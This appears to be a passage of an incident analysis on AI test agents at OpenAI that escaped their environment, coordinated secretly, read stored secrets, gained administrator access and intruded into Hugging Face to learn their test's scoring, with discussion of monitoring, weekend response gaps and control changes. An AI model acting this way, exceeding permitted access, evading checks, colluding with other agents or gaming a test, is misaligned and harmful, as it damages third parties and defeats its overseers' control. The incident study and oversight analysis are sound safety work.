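Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May. The on-call staff knew about the messages by 27 June. But the leaders did not know that the agents had built themselves a way to communicate, or why it mattered.

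The responders repaired the flaw the agents had used and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It restarted the tests on Tuesday 7 July. About three hours after the first agents in METR's main records started, agents had reached the internet again. It was late on a working afternoon in San Francisco, so a shortage of weekend staff cannot explain why they got through.

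It also cannot explain why OpenAI reports no alert on any of the nine working days from 7 to 17 July. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but had not switched it on for these tests. On Friday 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not suspect its agents until the following Monday. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, considers the week that OpenAI went without noticing one of the main findings.

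OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In San Francisco, that would have been Thursday evening at the latest, with a working day left before the weekend. The estimate probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. But it suggests that there was enough evidence to act on during the week.

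The agents were no substitute for human monitors. A few refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to warn a person and only three to six that considered it.

The morning of Sunday 19 July is the best candidate for a weekend gap at OpenAI. The alert came at 5:03 a.m. San Francisco time, and responders began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI does not say when a person first looked at the alert. The response might have been just as slow at 5 a.m. on a weekday, but there is no way to tell without response times for weekday alerts.

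### Hugging Face's weekend

The case for reduced vigilance is stronger at Hugging Face. Agents first ran their own commands on its servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, just after noon in New York and early evening in Paris. According to OpenAI, they took less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrative control across several groups of machines. They had therefore done much of the damage by early Sunday. Hugging Face shut them out on Monday, the first working day, nearly 58 hours after the agents first extracted data.

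In its disclosure three days later, Hugging Face said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This suggests that weekend alerts had not worked well before. But the company did not say that anyone had missed an alert, and it credited the discovery to AI software that connected several separate signals, which may have taken time to build up. It was also faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days to discovery.

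If someone had been paged on Saturday afternoon, the intrusion might have been limited to a few servers instead of the 41 on which the agents eventually ran code. It might also have been limited if it had happened on a weekday, because the staff in New York would have been at work for several hours after the first commands ran. In either case, somebody would have had to recognise the signals that quickly, which OpenAI's responders had failed to do even though they were at work and looking at them.

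### Did the agents choose the weekend?

None of the reports shows that the agents chose to act on the weekend, although the daily counts could suggest it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the number of actions Hugging Face reconstructed for each day: 3,779 on Thursday 9 July, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Saturday and Sunday account for 66% of the actions but only 45% of the time the log covers.

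The agents' behaviour on Friday is strong evidence that they did not deliberately time the attack for the weekend. They found working Hugging Face credentials that morning (UTC) and spent the rest of the day trying to reach private data. An attacker waiting for the weekend would have held off. The agents failed on Friday, but one of them found a way in early on Saturday, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active in the group quickly joined the attack.

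OpenAI's schedule explains much of the timing of the agents' activity. Wijk and colleagues found that the number of active agents rose as further batches started on 10 and 11 July. Activity dropped sharply at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, apparently because something outside had ended their runs. It was still Saturday evening in San Francisco, with all of Sunday to come. The agents also had limited computing time, so waiting several days for a quieter moment would have used up much of their chance to act.

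The agents' motive was also unrelated to the date. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring. None of the seven kinds of motive the investigators list concerns the day of the week or how many people were on duty. This fits Barak's argument that current models' misbehaviour is usually related to their task.

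According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about avoiding detection by people. An agent that thinks so little about human monitors has no reason to wait until they are off duty. Agents did sometimes wait, but the reports describe them doing so to coordinate with other agents.

The dates of OpenAI's three alerts are not good evidence that the agents planned to act on weekends. All three alerts fell on weekends, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but an alert marks when OpenAI's tools caught something, which can be long after it began. Apart from the failure of 4 July, OpenAI's table of key events lists actions by the agents before the intrusion on twelve dates between 20 April and 10 July. All twelve were weekdays by UTC, although one action on Monday 29 June happened late on Sunday evening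 in San Francisco.

Even if the weekend gave the agents more time inside Hugging Face, OpenAI says the whole effort did not improve their test scores. The agents were trying to get past a check that they believed was part of the scoring, but OpenAI had not included that check.

### Gaps in the evidence

The independent investigation covers the agents much better than it covers the people. OpenAI limited it to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not include how staff had handled the alerts, and the events of 19 July fell outside the dates. OpenAI is therefore the main source for its own decisions, and it had reason to word its account carefully because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it two or three days before the report appeared. But some of its admissions, such as the decision of 27 June and the warning from late May, are unflattering and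 therefore easier to believe.

The findings about the agents' reasoning have a different weakness. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of them. They noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out, and they found that it too readily accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. It may also have overlooked some reasoning about human watchers. The investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, but an error of an hour or two would not make the failed attempts on Friday evidence of a plan to wait for Saturday.

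One incident also cannot show how AI oversight usually performs at weekends. Anthropic and Meta have both said their models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios. If they and OpenAI published the times of each alert and the first human response, researchers could compare weekends with weekdays.

### What each company changed

On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

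The rule would probably have helped on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Even if it had taken the full 30 minutes to page someone, and the responders had then used their full half-hour, the tests would have stopped by 13:03 UTC, 100 minutes before the agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43.

This planned change might not have altered the decision of 27 June. The staff on call had already found an explanation for the alert, and they could have dismissed it within half an hour because it came from an authorised test. To address that mistake more directly, OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report to other teams, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

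OpenAI also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It isolated its test environments more strictly and paused part of its training of new models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August. Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and improved its alerts.

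In August, OpenAI was still working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. Of the changes, this one would help most at night and on holidays, but it will also stop some harmless tests. Suppose it and the 30-minute rule together handle 20 severe alerts a month, of which one is real, and staff can clear 15 of the 19 false ones in time. OpenAI would then stop four harmless tests for every dangerous one, a minor drawback if the dangerous one resembles the test of July 2026. If the 15 false alerts that staff clear lead to alert fatigue, they may do more harm in the long run than the four stopped tests.
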